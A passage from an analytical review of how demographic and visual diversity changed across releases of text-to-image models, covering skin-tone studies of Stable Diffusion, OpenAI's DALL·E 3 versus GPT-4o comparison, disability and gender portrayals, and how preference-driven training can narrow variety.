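Wilson and colleagues also compared individual pictures with the baseline. In XL, 64.82% of the pictures of stigmatised people were closer to their prompt's average tone than the plain prompt's pictures were, on average, to theirs. The shares for versions 1.5 and 2.1 were 60.48% and 60.29%. The researchers take these majorities as a sign that stigmatised people look more alike than others, but that doesn't follow, because a few very large distances can raise an average while most pictures stay below it. In version 1.5, most pictures of stigmatised people had distances below the baseline's mean, even though the stigmatised identities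 were slightly more varied than the baseline on average (8.17 against 7.98).

### Figures that don't match

Several of the paper's headline numbers are wrong or mislabelled. The abstract gives 60.29% as the share of stigmatised identities that XL depicts as less diverse than the baseline. That figure is for version 2.1, and it is a share of pictures, not identities. The main text gives the corresponding figure for XL, 64.82%.

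The paper also states that XL had 37.40% more pictures with a ΔE below 5 than version 1.5, and 38.98% more than version 2.1. But the shares it lists are 31.49% for 1.5, 29.91% for 2.1 and 66.89% for XL, which give increases of 35.40 and 36.98 percentage points. The stated figures would match if XL's share were 68.89%, so one digit is probably wrong. Even then, the increases would be in percentage points. In relative terms, XL's share was more than double that of either earlier version.

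A third slip makes the narrowing look smaller than it was. In its list of contributions, the paper describes the skin tones of stigmatised identities as 29.81% less differentiable and 21.36% darker in XL than in version 1.5, but those figures apply only to the seven ethnic identities. Across all 93 identities, ΔE fell by 44% and lightness by about 14%.

The central result survives these errors. The averages of 8.17, 8.37 and 4.56 can be recalculated from the 12 category figures, and they match.

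### Darker skin for ethnic identities

Average lightness for the seven ethnic identities fell from 62.2 in version 1.5 to 54.8 in 2.1 and 48.9 in XL. For the plain prompt, it fell from 66.8 to 58.1 and then barely changed, at 58.3 in XL. Version 2.1 therefore depicted darker people with both kinds of prompt, while XL darkened them further only when the prompt named an ethnic identity.

The average lightness of pictures of Black or African American people fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL. Wilson and colleagues call the extent of this darkening unique to that identity, though pictures of the other six ethnic identities also darkened, by about 4.6 points on average. A darker average isn't a fault in itself, but an average lightness as low as XL's for Black people, combined with little variation, would leave out many who have lighter skin.

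The researchers see another stereotype in the pictures of multiracial people, whose average lightness was 60 or less in both 2.1 and XL. They classify this as dark skin and interpret it as hypodescent, which means assigning people with mixed ancestry to the more marginalised group. In the United States, most multiracial people are white in combination with another race. But pictures from the plain prompt also averaged below 60 in both releases, so they too would count as showing dark skin on average. To support the claim, the multiracial average would have to be clearly darker than the average for a mixture of the relevant groups.

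The abstract also describes racial and ethnic identities as more uniform in skin tone than other identities. This was true of version 1.5, where only one of the 12 categories was less varied, but in XL the ethnic identities had more variety than the plain prompt and seven of the other categories. Their variety fell by about 30% between 1.5 and XL, less than the 40% fall for the plain prompt.

### Did older versions only look more varied?

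The strongest objection to the whole result is that older releases had more image defects, which can inflate ΔE as well as similarity scores. An orange tint, harsh lighting or a malformed face can produce an unusual skin measurement even if the model always draws the same kind of person.

The method can't separate such defects from real variety. Thong and colleagues designed it to measure *apparent* skin colour, the colour in the picture, which includes tints, lighting and make-up. When they used software to change the lighting on a face, measured lightness moved by up to 6 points while hue stayed stable. The network that finds skin may also introduce errors. It was trained on photographs of celebrities, so on a distorted face it might mark hair or background as skin.

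Wilson and colleagues tried to limit the problem by asking for daylight and a neutral background, and by discarding pictures in which skin filled less than 10% of the frame. They acknowledge that the skin network may work less well on generated pictures and that lighting may still vary. They don't report how many pictures they discarded for each release.

Independent sources of variation add as squares, so if people in version 1.5 were really no more varied than in XL, defects would, as a rough estimate, have to contribute an extra √(8.17² − 4.56²), or about 6.8. Ordinary changes in lighting are unlikely to add that much, since the largest shift in the relighting test was 6 points. Tints and badly marked skin could add more.

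Photographs of real people provide a somewhat useful baseline. Wilson and colleagues compared their generated pictures with studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database and with two large web collections, CelebA (celebrities) and FFHQ (photographs from Flickr). The table gives the standard deviation of each measure. Some of the hue figures were calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Pictures | Lightness | Hue |
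|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 11.1 | about 14° |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.2 | about 7° |
| Chicago Face Database | 10.1 | about 5° |
| CelebA | 10.7 | about 14° |
| FFHQ | 12.0 | about 17° |

The hue figures support the objection. Version 2.1 resembles photographs from the web, with their tints and odd lighting, while XL is closer to studio portraits, though its spread is wider than theirs. Much of the lost variation in hue could therefore be a loss of tints. The abstract gives only the comparisons in which XL varied less than real faces. Thong and colleagues attribute the Chicago set's narrower spread to the photographers' control of conditions. This is more convincing than Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that the set varies less because it is small, since 739 faces are enough to estimate a spread.

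The difference in lightness is harder to dismiss. XL's spread is 19% below that of the studio portraits, where lighting adds little variation. XL's spread is also pooled across all 94 prompts, including ethnic identities with very different average lightness, so the spread within a typical prompt is probably even smaller. This suggests that XL draws too narrow a range of light and dark skin, at least compared with the people in the portrait database.

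However, the comparison can't show how much variety XL lost. Version 2.1's total spread was realistic, but we don't know how much of it came from different people and how much from defects. The three collections also aren't a fair sample of any population. The Chicago database deliberately includes people from several ethnic groups, which widens its range.

A better control would use the whites of the eyes to estimate the tint in each picture, remove it, and measure the skin again. People who don't know which release made each picture could also discard malformed faces and wrongly marked skin. If XL still scored far below 2.1, the loss would be real. Wilson and colleagues planned to release their code and data, so another team could do this without designing a new study.

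Until someone does, the most reasonable reading is that XL narrowed the range of skin tones, but by less than 46%. The drop is large and appears in almost every category, and XL's range of lightness is narrow even compared with that of studio portraits. But defects probably account for part of the drop, and perhaps for much of the change in hue.

### Similar faces within a racial group

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* measured similarity across whole faces, not just skin tone, using 1,000 XL pictures for each of six racial groups. Software cropped each face, and a face-recognition network turned it into an embedding. The researchers then calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to all the others in its group.

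Middle Eastern people looked most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White people looked least alike. In a small sample the researchers inspected, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin, and all the women seemed to be wearing traditional clothes.

However, the face-recognition network may be more accurate for some groups than others. Thong and colleagues note that vision systems from the West often perform worse on Asian faces. A network that is poor at telling a group's members apart will rate them as more similar. Running the same test on photographs of real people from each group would show how much of the gap comes from the network.

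The researchers also built SDXL-Div, a version of XL meant to make people in the same group look less alike. They labelled about 16,000 photographs from FFHQ by race with their own classifier, then trained XL further on them using LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Average similarity fell for every group. It fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino people.

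This comparison is more reliable than the one between groups, because the same network scored the same group before and after the further training. Some of the gain in variety may come from expressions and lighting, which vary more in FFHQ than in XL's pictures. Still, a modest amount of further training produced more varied faces, so XL's design doesn't force them to look alike. The study didn't test any earlier release, so it can't show whether XL's faces were more alike than those of 1.5 or 2.1.

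It does provide evidence that such sameness affects viewers. In a survey experiment, people looked at six XL pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men and then estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Their estimates were higher than those of people who saw no pictures. Six pictures from SDXL-Div, with varying amounts of facial hair, lowered the estimates. Telling people that the pictures were AI-generated made no significant difference.

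### Younger faces in Stable Diffusion 3.5

The main evidence on a release after XL is about age. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 3.5 Medium. The prompts named a race (Asian, Black or white), a gender and sometimes one of ten descriptions, such as "intelligent" or "unhappy". Each combination had 200 pictures, for a total of 13,200 faces per release.

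FairFace's age labels showed a shift towards younger faces in 3.5 for both women and men, and a wider range of ages in 2.1. Positive descriptions mostly produced younger people than negative ones did, especially among women. When the researchers looked through the pictures, they saw that "unhappy" women in 2.1 mainly had exaggerated frowns. In 3.5, these women also looked older and less groomed, and wore no make-up.

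This is weaker evidence than the skin-tone study. Doh and colleagues chart the age distributions but give no score for their spread, and they acknowledge that automatic age labels may be biased. The smoother skin in more polished pictures could make FairFace underestimate ages, and the rougher pictures from 2.1 could produce scattered age labels for people who were all meant to be about 30. Having people estimate the ages in a mixed sample would help rule this out. The study also didn't include XL or version 3, so it can't show which release brought the change.

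The researchers found that in both releases, "Asian" produced only people who looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese, and none who looked South, Southeast or Central Asian. A model could make these faces much more varied and still misrepresent the continent.

The study is also relevant to the default gender shares in Gupta and Brown's audit because it tested DeepFace, the classifier they used. When the prompt asked for a woman with no further description, DeepFace classified the person as a woman in 51.1% of the pictures from version 2.1 and 76.5% of those from 3.5 Medium. It classified at least 99.6% of the men correctly in both versions. FairFace was much more consistent, correctly classifying 96.8% of the women from version 2.1 and 99.8% of those from 3.5 Medium.

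Gupta and Brown measured 23% women in version 2.1 and 30% in 3 Medium. If DeepFace made errors at the same rates on their pictures, the true shares would be about 44% and 39%, a decline instead of an improvement. Those error rates may not apply to their pictures, since 3.5 Medium is a different model from 3 Medium and a third of the people in this test were Black, a group in which DeepFace missed even more of the women. But such a large change in the error rate makes the recovery in version 3 Medium much less certain.

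### The default wheelchair

Image generators can keep depicting people in a group as alike through several releases, and disabled people are one example. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used an object detector to list what was in them. Nearly all contained a wheelchair, though most disabled people don't use one and many disabilities aren't visible.

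More specific prompts produced other stock images. People with a limb difference usually wore shorts, which drew attention to their legs, and people with a chronic illness often lay in hospital beds with their faces covered.

Later models kept the wheelchair. Tevissen (2024), in *Disability Representations*, requested "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman" from four generators and had people label the results:

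| Model | In a wheelchair (men / women) | Looks over 40 (men / women) | Looks sad (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 99.9% / 99.9% | 98.7% / 61.5% | 52.3% / 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98% / 98% | 92% / 72% | 62% / 40% |
| Midjourney v6 | 100% / 100% | 70% / 54% | 78% / 78% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98% / 100% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

The SDXL Turbo figures come from 2,000 pictures per prompt and the others from 50. Version 2.1 was already close to 100% on this measure, so scores had almost no room to get worse, and a steady score isn't reassuring.

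DALL·E 3 avoided the stereotype of disabled people as old and sad, but its pictures weren't necessarily more varied. None of its disabled people looked sad, whereas about half of SDXL Turbo's disabled men did. Tevissen suspects that OpenAI added hidden instructions to the prompts, and asks whether replacing one bias with another is a solution.

In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the default another way, using CLIP embeddings to compare pictures of "a person with a disability" with pictures of people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment. They used 100 pictures per prompt. In XL, pictures from the general prompt had an average similarity of 0.90 to those of people with a mobility impairment, 0.82 to those of deaf people and 0.81 to those of blind people. In DALL·E 3, the figures were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.80.

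Both models therefore depicted disability mainly as a problem with movement, and XL did so more strongly. DALL·E 3's similarity scores were more spread out, which suggests that its pictures were more varied. But it also showed people in a wider range of settings, so the people themselves may differ less than the scores suggest.

Greater variety didn't make every group look better. Tian and colleagues also generated pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, then showed three raters pairs of pictures, one from XL and one from DALL·E 3, and asked which conveyed a more negative mood. The raters chose DALL·E 3's in 66 of 93 judgements, although only one rater's choices were statistically significant on their own. Automatic analysis gave the opposite result, classing the overall mood as negative in 99.3% of XL's pictures and 88.0% of DALL·E 3's. The researchers think the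 software missed the dark rooms and isolated figures in DALL·E 3's more detailed scenes.

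## What is known about DALL·E, ChatGPT Images, Imagen and Midjourney

Few published tests compare two releases of a commercial generator under the same conditions. The clearest, by OpenAI, found that the newer release depicted more varied people. Most other evidence comes from studies that each tested one release in its own way, and their results differ too much to combine into a trend.

### OpenAI's comparison of DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o

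When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, it published demographic results for that model and for DALL·E 3. It tested both models with underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as "three construction workers". The rows on mixed prompts give the share of prompts that produced more than one gender, race or skin tone in 20 tries.

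| Measure | Individuals: DALL·E 3 | Individuals: GPT-4o | Groups: DALL·E 3 | Groups: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
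| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Mixed prompts, gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Mixed prompts, race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Mixed prompts, skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

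(DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI says it adjusted all its figures to total 100%.)

Every entropy and every share of mixed prompts rose from DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o, with larger gains for race and skin tone than for gender. GPT-4o also did better on prompts where variety would be a mistake, such as "the founding fathers". Its pictures showed the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3, so the extra variety didn't come from varying people on every prompt.

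OpenAI tested its own product, and its tables don't give the number of prompts or any margin of error. The comparison also covers more than the image models, because ChatGPT passed requests to DALL·E 3, a separate tool, while GPT-4o generates images itself. Still, a fall of 23 percentage points in the white share of individuals is too large to dismiss as rounding or sampling error.

### What the averages hide

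The newer release depicted East Asian people less often, both as individuals and in groups. Even with Indian and Southeast Asian people included, the Asian share fell from 7% to 4% of individuals and from 13% to 7% of people in groups. The share of white people also fell, and most of that drop was offset by an increase in the share of Black people, which rose by 19 points among individuals.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased "across all of our metrics". GPT-4o did score better on all of them, but none tracks a single group. Entropy, for instance, rises when the shares become more even overall, even if one small group shrinks. GPT-4o clearly came closer to equal shares for the seven categories, but its share of Asian people moved further from their share of the world's population.

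OpenAI's gender entropies appear to be averages of the entropy within each prompt, since they are far below the values for all prompts pooled together. OpenAI doesn't report pooled entropies, but its rounded shares of men imply 0.58 for DALL·E 3 and 0.74 for GPT-4o. The same calculation for race gives 0.21 and 0.53, also above the published 0.13 and 0.36.

If so, the difference between the pooled and published values measures how strongly the prompt determines a person's gender. That difference grew slightly, from 0.41 to 0.47, which accounts for 0.06 of the 0.16 rise in pooled entropy. The other 0.10 is extra variety that a user would see by repeating one request. Because the gender mix of GPT-4o's images varied more from prompt to prompt, the model may have drawn more women partly by drawing them for particular prompts.

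Gender also still varied little within prompts. For 54% of the prompts for individuals, GPT-4o drew the same gender in all 20 pictures. If those prompts have an entropy of zero, the remaining 46% must average about 0.59, or roughly 3 people of the less common gender in 20 pictures. The same reasoning gives about 2 in 20 for the prompts where DALL·E 3 drew both genders.

### What companies published about later releases

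In 2025, OpenAI named entropy and the share of mixed prompts as "key metrics for measuring progress" on gender. Its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't report these or any other demographic results. The card instead reports how well filters catch banned content, based on 3,112 pictures from prompts written to break the rules.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares releases but has no demographic results either. OpenAI ran the same rule-breaking prompts on version 2.0 and two 2.5 models, broke the results down into nine policy areas and tested the differences for significance. Unsafe pictures got past the filters for 1.64% of prompts in version 2.0 and for 1.09% and 1.41% in the 2.5 models. The same method would work for comparing the people shown in ordinary pictures. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell from the cards whether the range of people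 has narrowed.

For version 1.5, the 2.0 card links to a launch announcement, whereas for GPT-4o it links to a system card.

Google published a comparison of Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 in which far fewer prompts produced only one gender with Imagen 3. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* states that specialist teams independent of the developers evaluated representation. It also reports that Imagen 4 did as well as Imagen 3 or better in the development team's safety evaluations, but those covered violations such as violence and hate, so they don't show whether Imagen 4 depicts a wider or narrower range of people.

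An outside test gives some reason for concern about Imagen 4. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell prompts based on places, occupations and surnames, then compared the images with public demographic data. Of the three, Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people most and produced lighter, more uniform skin tones. The study didn't include Imagen 3, so Imagen 4 could still be an improvement on it.

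### One test across three Midjourney versions

Alvero and colleagues compared successive releases of two commercial products by giving the same prompts to Midjourney 6, 7 and 8 and to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 2. But their audit measures how attractive the faces look, and its automated scores and human raters disagree about the trend across releases.

In automated scores, Midjourney's faces were more attractive than photographs of real people by 0.88 standard deviations in version 6, 0.77 in version 7 and 0.36 in version 8. In human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap grew from 0.97 points to 1.57 and then 1.62. For OpenAI, the gap in automated scores fell from 1.15 standard deviations to 0.65. The gap in human ratings fell from 2.06 points to 1.81, a change that could be due to chance.

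The people in Midjourney's pictures appeared to be becoming more ordinary when judged by the automated scores alone. Human ratings are better evidence of how people see the faces, but they cover only 20 to 59 pictures per Midjourney version.

To compare the mix of people that these three Midjourney versions and two OpenAI versions depict by default, someone would still have to label the audit's pictures from prompts that didn't specify the person's sex or racial group.

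### Three platforms at two dates

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) preregistered their independent study, *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, and labelled gender by hand. A second person checked a fifth of the labels and agreed with all of them.

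The researchers made half of the pictures in early March 2025 and half four weeks later. They used the same versions both times, so the two rounds reduce the risk that a brief fluctuation skewed the results, but they can't show differences between releases. The main results combine both rounds. The table shows the percentage of women for each prompt, with each figure based on 64 pictures.

| "Color portrait photograph of a ..." | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
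|---|---|---|---|
| person | 48.4% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| warm person | 45.3% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| competent person | 28.1% | 42.2% | 0% |

Weinmann and colleagues had expected more men than women for the plain prompt, but found the opposite in two of the three systems. Adding "competent" raised the share of men across all three from 26.6% to 76.6%. (The paper describes men as nine times more likely with that word, but it was the odds that rose ninefold. The share almost tripled.)

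The study also found uniformity in facial expressions, which gender and race scores would not measure. In portraits where the prompt specified gender, everyone DALL·E 3 drew was smiling, as were 97.3% of the people XL drew. Only two of the people Midjourney drew were smiling.

### Hospital leaders

Studies of medical professions show how hard it is to compare results from different papers. Gisselbaek and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each of four kinds of hospital executive with each of three models in October 2024, and compared the results with data from up to 4,397 US hospitals. These are the percentages of men:

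| Role | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Imagen 3 | US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 96% | 68% | 73.2% |
| Chief financial officer | 100% | 84% | 42% | 65.2% |
| Chief medical officer | 100% | 91% | 53% | 85.7% |
| Chief nursing officer | 46% | 7% | 38% | 9.4% |
| All four | 86.5% | 69.5% | 50.3% | 60.1% |

Midjourney looks more balanced than DALL·E 3 in the bottom row only because it drew nearly all the chief nursing officers as women. The average distance from an even split within each role was 41 points for Midjourney, 38.5 for DALL·E 3 and about 10 for Imagen. Midjourney was the closest of the three to real hospitals, with an average gap of about 12 points, compared with 22 for Imagen and 28 for DALL·E 3.

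Comparing the 86.5% figure for DALL·E 3 with another paper's figure for a later OpenAI release could be misleading, because another study of the same DALL·E version, from a few months earlier, found almost the reverse. In July and August 2024, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026, *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*) asked for images of critical care physicians. For those treating adults, DALL·E 3 drew 78.3% women and 90.0% non-white people. For the hospital executives, it drew 13.5% women and 5.5% non-white people.

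The difference in roles doesn't seem to fully explain this. In images from Midjourney 6.0, which both studies tested, women made up 9.3% of the critical care physicians and 9% of the chief medical officers. DALL·E 3 drew no women as chief medical officers. The cause may therefore be specific to OpenAI's product, such as hidden changes to the user's request. The studies also worded their prompts differently, with one asking for "a photo of the face" and the other for "an image".

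Choi and colleagues used a newer version of DALL·E than an earlier study of critical care physicians, which tested DALL·E 2, and they offer this as a reason why their results differ. They report, however, that the earlier study found too many women in Midjourney 6.0's pictures, while they found too few using the same version. Since the Midjourney results reversed without a new release, the DALL·E results could also have changed for some other reason.

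### One release, many results

Other tests of DALL·E 3 disagree just as widely. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by women's share of the jobs in Finland. Where that share was between 40% and 60%, only two of the people DALL·E 3 drew (3.2%) were women, compared with 48.4% for another generator, Ideogram. But *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found more women than men in most of DALL·E's results, including a set of data scientists who were all women. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI was altering their prompts, which they suggest is the reason.

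| Test of DALL·E 3 | Request | Women |
|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Mirror* | Occupations with 40–60% women in Finland | 3.2% |
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | Hospital executives | 13.5% |
| OpenAI | Individuals, such as "a doctor" | 14% |
| Weinmann and colleagues | Portrait of a person, through Bing | 48.4% |
| Choi and colleagues | Critical care physicians for adults | 78.3% |

The results of these studies differ by up to 75 points, more than ten times the seven-point change that OpenAI measured between DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. Someone could therefore make the next release look much better or much worse by choosing which study to use as the baseline.

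Limiting the comparison to studies that asked for "a person", which might seem safer, suggests that gender balance improved from DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3, then lost part of that gain in GPT Image 1.5. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) found that 70% of the people in DALL·E 2's pictures were men. Weinmann and colleagues found 51.6% for DALL·E 3, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found 63.7% for GPT Image 1.5.

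But the first figure comes from 50 pictures, so the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The prompts also differ. One is for a colour portrait photograph, and another ends in "photorealistic". Such differences can change the results a lot. Stable Diffusion XL produced 12.5% men with Weinmann and colleagues' portrait prompt, but 65% men in the earlier set of 10,000 pictures made with the prompt "a photo of a person".

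Balestri's results show the same sensitivity to the prompt within a single study. He generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". The average is 70.6%, but would be 85% without "someone".

Google's Nano Banana generated mostly women for all four prompts, with an average of 6.3% men. The classifier was DeepFace, which often mislabels women as men in some models' pictures. It labelled 99.5% of Nano Banana's pictures of "someone" as women, so it can't have mislabelled many women in that set. Its error rate for GPT Image 1.5 could still be higher.

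Studies from different years sometimes agree. *A Friendly Face* (2023) found that an early version of Midjourney tended to draw women for "portrait of a person", while DALL·E tended to draw men. Two years later, Midjourney still favoured women in Weinmann and colleagues' portraits. These studies are more reasonable to compare than most because their prompts were worded similarly, but the results suggest only that Midjourney's leaning towards women persisted and don't measure any change in it.

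### Did GPT Image 1.5 undo the gains on race?

The most worrying comparison is between the races of the people drawn by GPT-4o and by the next release, GPT Image 1.5. In OpenAI's own test, 67% of the individuals GPT-4o drew were white and 19% were Black. In Balestri's pictures from GPT Image 1.5, 96.9% of the people were white and 2.4% were Black. If the two tests were comparable, the newer release would have lost all of GPT-4o's gains in racial variety.

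Labelling errors probably can't account for the whole difference. DeepFace might label some Latino or Middle Eastern people as white, but those groups made up only 10% of the people in GPT-4o's images. For errors to explain the whole difference, DeepFace would also have to mislabel most of the Black people. Balestri measured skin colour separately, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from very pale to very dark. Nearly 90% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 fell into the two palest types, and medium-to-dark skin was almost absent.

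The two sets of pictures therefore probably show different ranges of people, but the difference could come from the prompts. OpenAI's prompts included occupations and descriptions such as "happy", while Balestri's all asked for an unspecified human. He also used the model through a developer interface rather than through ChatGPT.

Comparing the same two sources on gender would suggest a gain in variety, the opposite of the result for race. The average entropy within Balestri's four prompts is about 0.57, roughly twice the 0.27 that OpenAI published for GPT-4o. It would be inconsistent to accept the apparent loss of racial variety and ignore the apparent gain in gender variety.

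OpenAI could settle the question by running its 2025 prompts on versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 and labelling the people the same way. Outside researchers could run Balestri's prompts, and some prompts about occupations, on each version still available.

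## How training for quality can narrow the range of people

Developers mostly judge an image generator by how appealing its individual pictures look and how closely they match the prompt. Both can improve while the people in the pictures become more alike. Variety could be lost when developers select the training pictures, pair them with captions, or tune the model towards pictures that people like. Some of these effects have good experimental support, but there is much less evidence that any of them explains a loss of variety in a particular release.

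### What preference scores leave out

Because raters judge single pictures, Stable Diffusion XL could have beaten version 2.1 by the same large margin even if it drew the same face every time for a given occupation, as long as that face looked good.

A preference score can even favour the narrower model. Suppose raters compare a generator's pictures of engineers with a rival's, and choose its younger engineers 60% of the time and its older ones 56% of the time. A version that draws both equally often wins 58% of the comparisons. A version that never draws an older engineer wins 60%. In general,

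preference score = Σ share of each kind of picture × win rate of that kind,

so the highest score comes from drawing only the most popular kind. If all kinds are equally popular, every mixture scores the same, including one with a single kind.

Scores for matching the prompt have the same gap because they rate each image separately. A picture of a man in a hard hat matches "an engineer", and fifty such pictures would each score just as well. A developer who uses these scores to choose between two training runs has no reason to notice that one of the resulting models no longer produces images of women.

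### Do newer models draw less varied objects?

If training for quality reduces variety in general, pictures of objects should show it too. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, compared 12 models on 100 common concepts, such as cookies and suitcases. A language model wrote six prompts per concept that left attributes such as shape and colour open, and each generator made 100 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" for each picture, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the answers. These are the scores for seven of the models:

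| Model | Entropy, six prompts pooled | Entropy within one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| DeepFloyd, smallest version | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| DeepFloyd, largest version | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.1 and the smallest DeepFloyd model tie for the highest pooled score, and FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium tie for the lowest. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3 Medium, the pooled score fell by 0.17 and the within-prompt score by 0.19, so a user would see the loss of diversity by repeating a single request.

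Larger models tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.7), but size is probably not the main cause. The denoising network in 3 Medium is smaller than XL's (about 2 billion parameters compared with 2.6 billion), yet 3 Medium's pictures were much less varied. The scores of DeepFloyd's largest and smallest versions differ by only 0.03. Rassin and colleagues make no causal claim, because the models also differ in data and architecture.

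Models that drew the requested object more reliably also produced less varied images. The researchers tracked how often GPT-4o found no valid answer, which in a hand-checked sample usually meant that the object was missing. Models with more of these failures had higher entropy, with a correlation of 0.8. Closer adherence to prompts may therefore reduce variety, but a comparison of a dozen models that differ in many ways can't establish that it does.

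Labelling errors could inflate the scores of older models by adding false variety. On pictures of cakes, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 88% of the time for version 1.4 and 91.2% for FLUX.1-dev. If both models drew only round cakes and the errors were spread evenly over five other shapes, the older model's entropy would be about 0.07 higher, less than half of the gap between the two models' overall scores.

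*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model draws by default separately from what it can draw on request. It tested 30 kinds of object with plain prompts, such as one for a table in a living room, and with prompts that named a colour, material or other attribute. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev produced less varied images by default than Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a smaller in-house model from Meta. As model size increased from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, models got better at producing requested attributes but varied them less when the prompt left them open.

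Clearer pictures could produce some of this trade-off on their own. The method uses a second model to estimate how likely it is that a picture shows, say, a red car, then subtracts the average likelihood for the other colours. The default score is 1 minus the average size of that difference. Suppose two generators draw only red cars, and the test covers only red and blue. If the first draws clear pictures, the likelihoods might be 0.95 for red and 0.05 for blue, which gives a default score of 0.1. If the second draws muddled pictures, the likelihoods might be 0.7 and 0.2, which gives a score of 0.5. The second generator would look more varied by default and less capable on request, even though both draw only red cars.

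Human judgements from Google DeepMind suggest the opposite. In the comparisons by Albuquerque and colleagues, no model did significantly better than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly outperform any model. DALL·E 3 outperformed only Imagen 2.5. All three Vendi Score rankings that the paper compares with the human results place Imagen 3 above Imagen 2.5. The researchers interpret the results as overall progress from older to newer models.

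These results don't necessarily contradict *GRADE*. Google's comparison includes no early version of Stable Diffusion, *GRADE* includes none of Google's models, and even the Flux models differ between the two. Google's raters counted the distinct values in a set of eight pictures, while *GRADE* measures entropy, which also depends on how evenly the values are spread. Seven red apples and one green one count as two colours, just as four of each would, but their entropy is much lower. A newer model could therefore produce apples in more colours while still drawing most of them red.

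The most recent scores come from Khanuja and colleagues, who had users type a prompt, look at four pictures and name an aspect they wanted to vary. The table shows how much the default pictures varied on that aspect, along with automatic scores for prompt match and predicted human preference.

| Model | Default variety | Match to prompt | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 0.889 | 11.55 |
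| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.143 | 0.912 | 10.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 0.831 | 8.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | 0.801 | 7.57 |

The models' ranking for predicted preference is exactly the reverse of their ranking for variety. After conversion back to an ordinary Vendi Score, four pictures from Qwen-Image were about as varied as 1.4 completely different ones, compared with 1.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The variety scores are probably all low partly because users chose the aspect after seeing the pictures, and people tend to ask for variation in whatever looks repetitive. The prompts may also differ between models, since about a quarter of the requests came from users of each one.

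The two newer models could still produce varied pictures. When a language model rewrote the prompts to differ on the requested aspect, the variety of Qwen-Image's pictures tripled, while the score for matching the original prompt fell by about 3%. The paper gives no default scores for GPT Image 2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, so it can't show how varied current commercial models' pictures are by default.

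### From bottles to people

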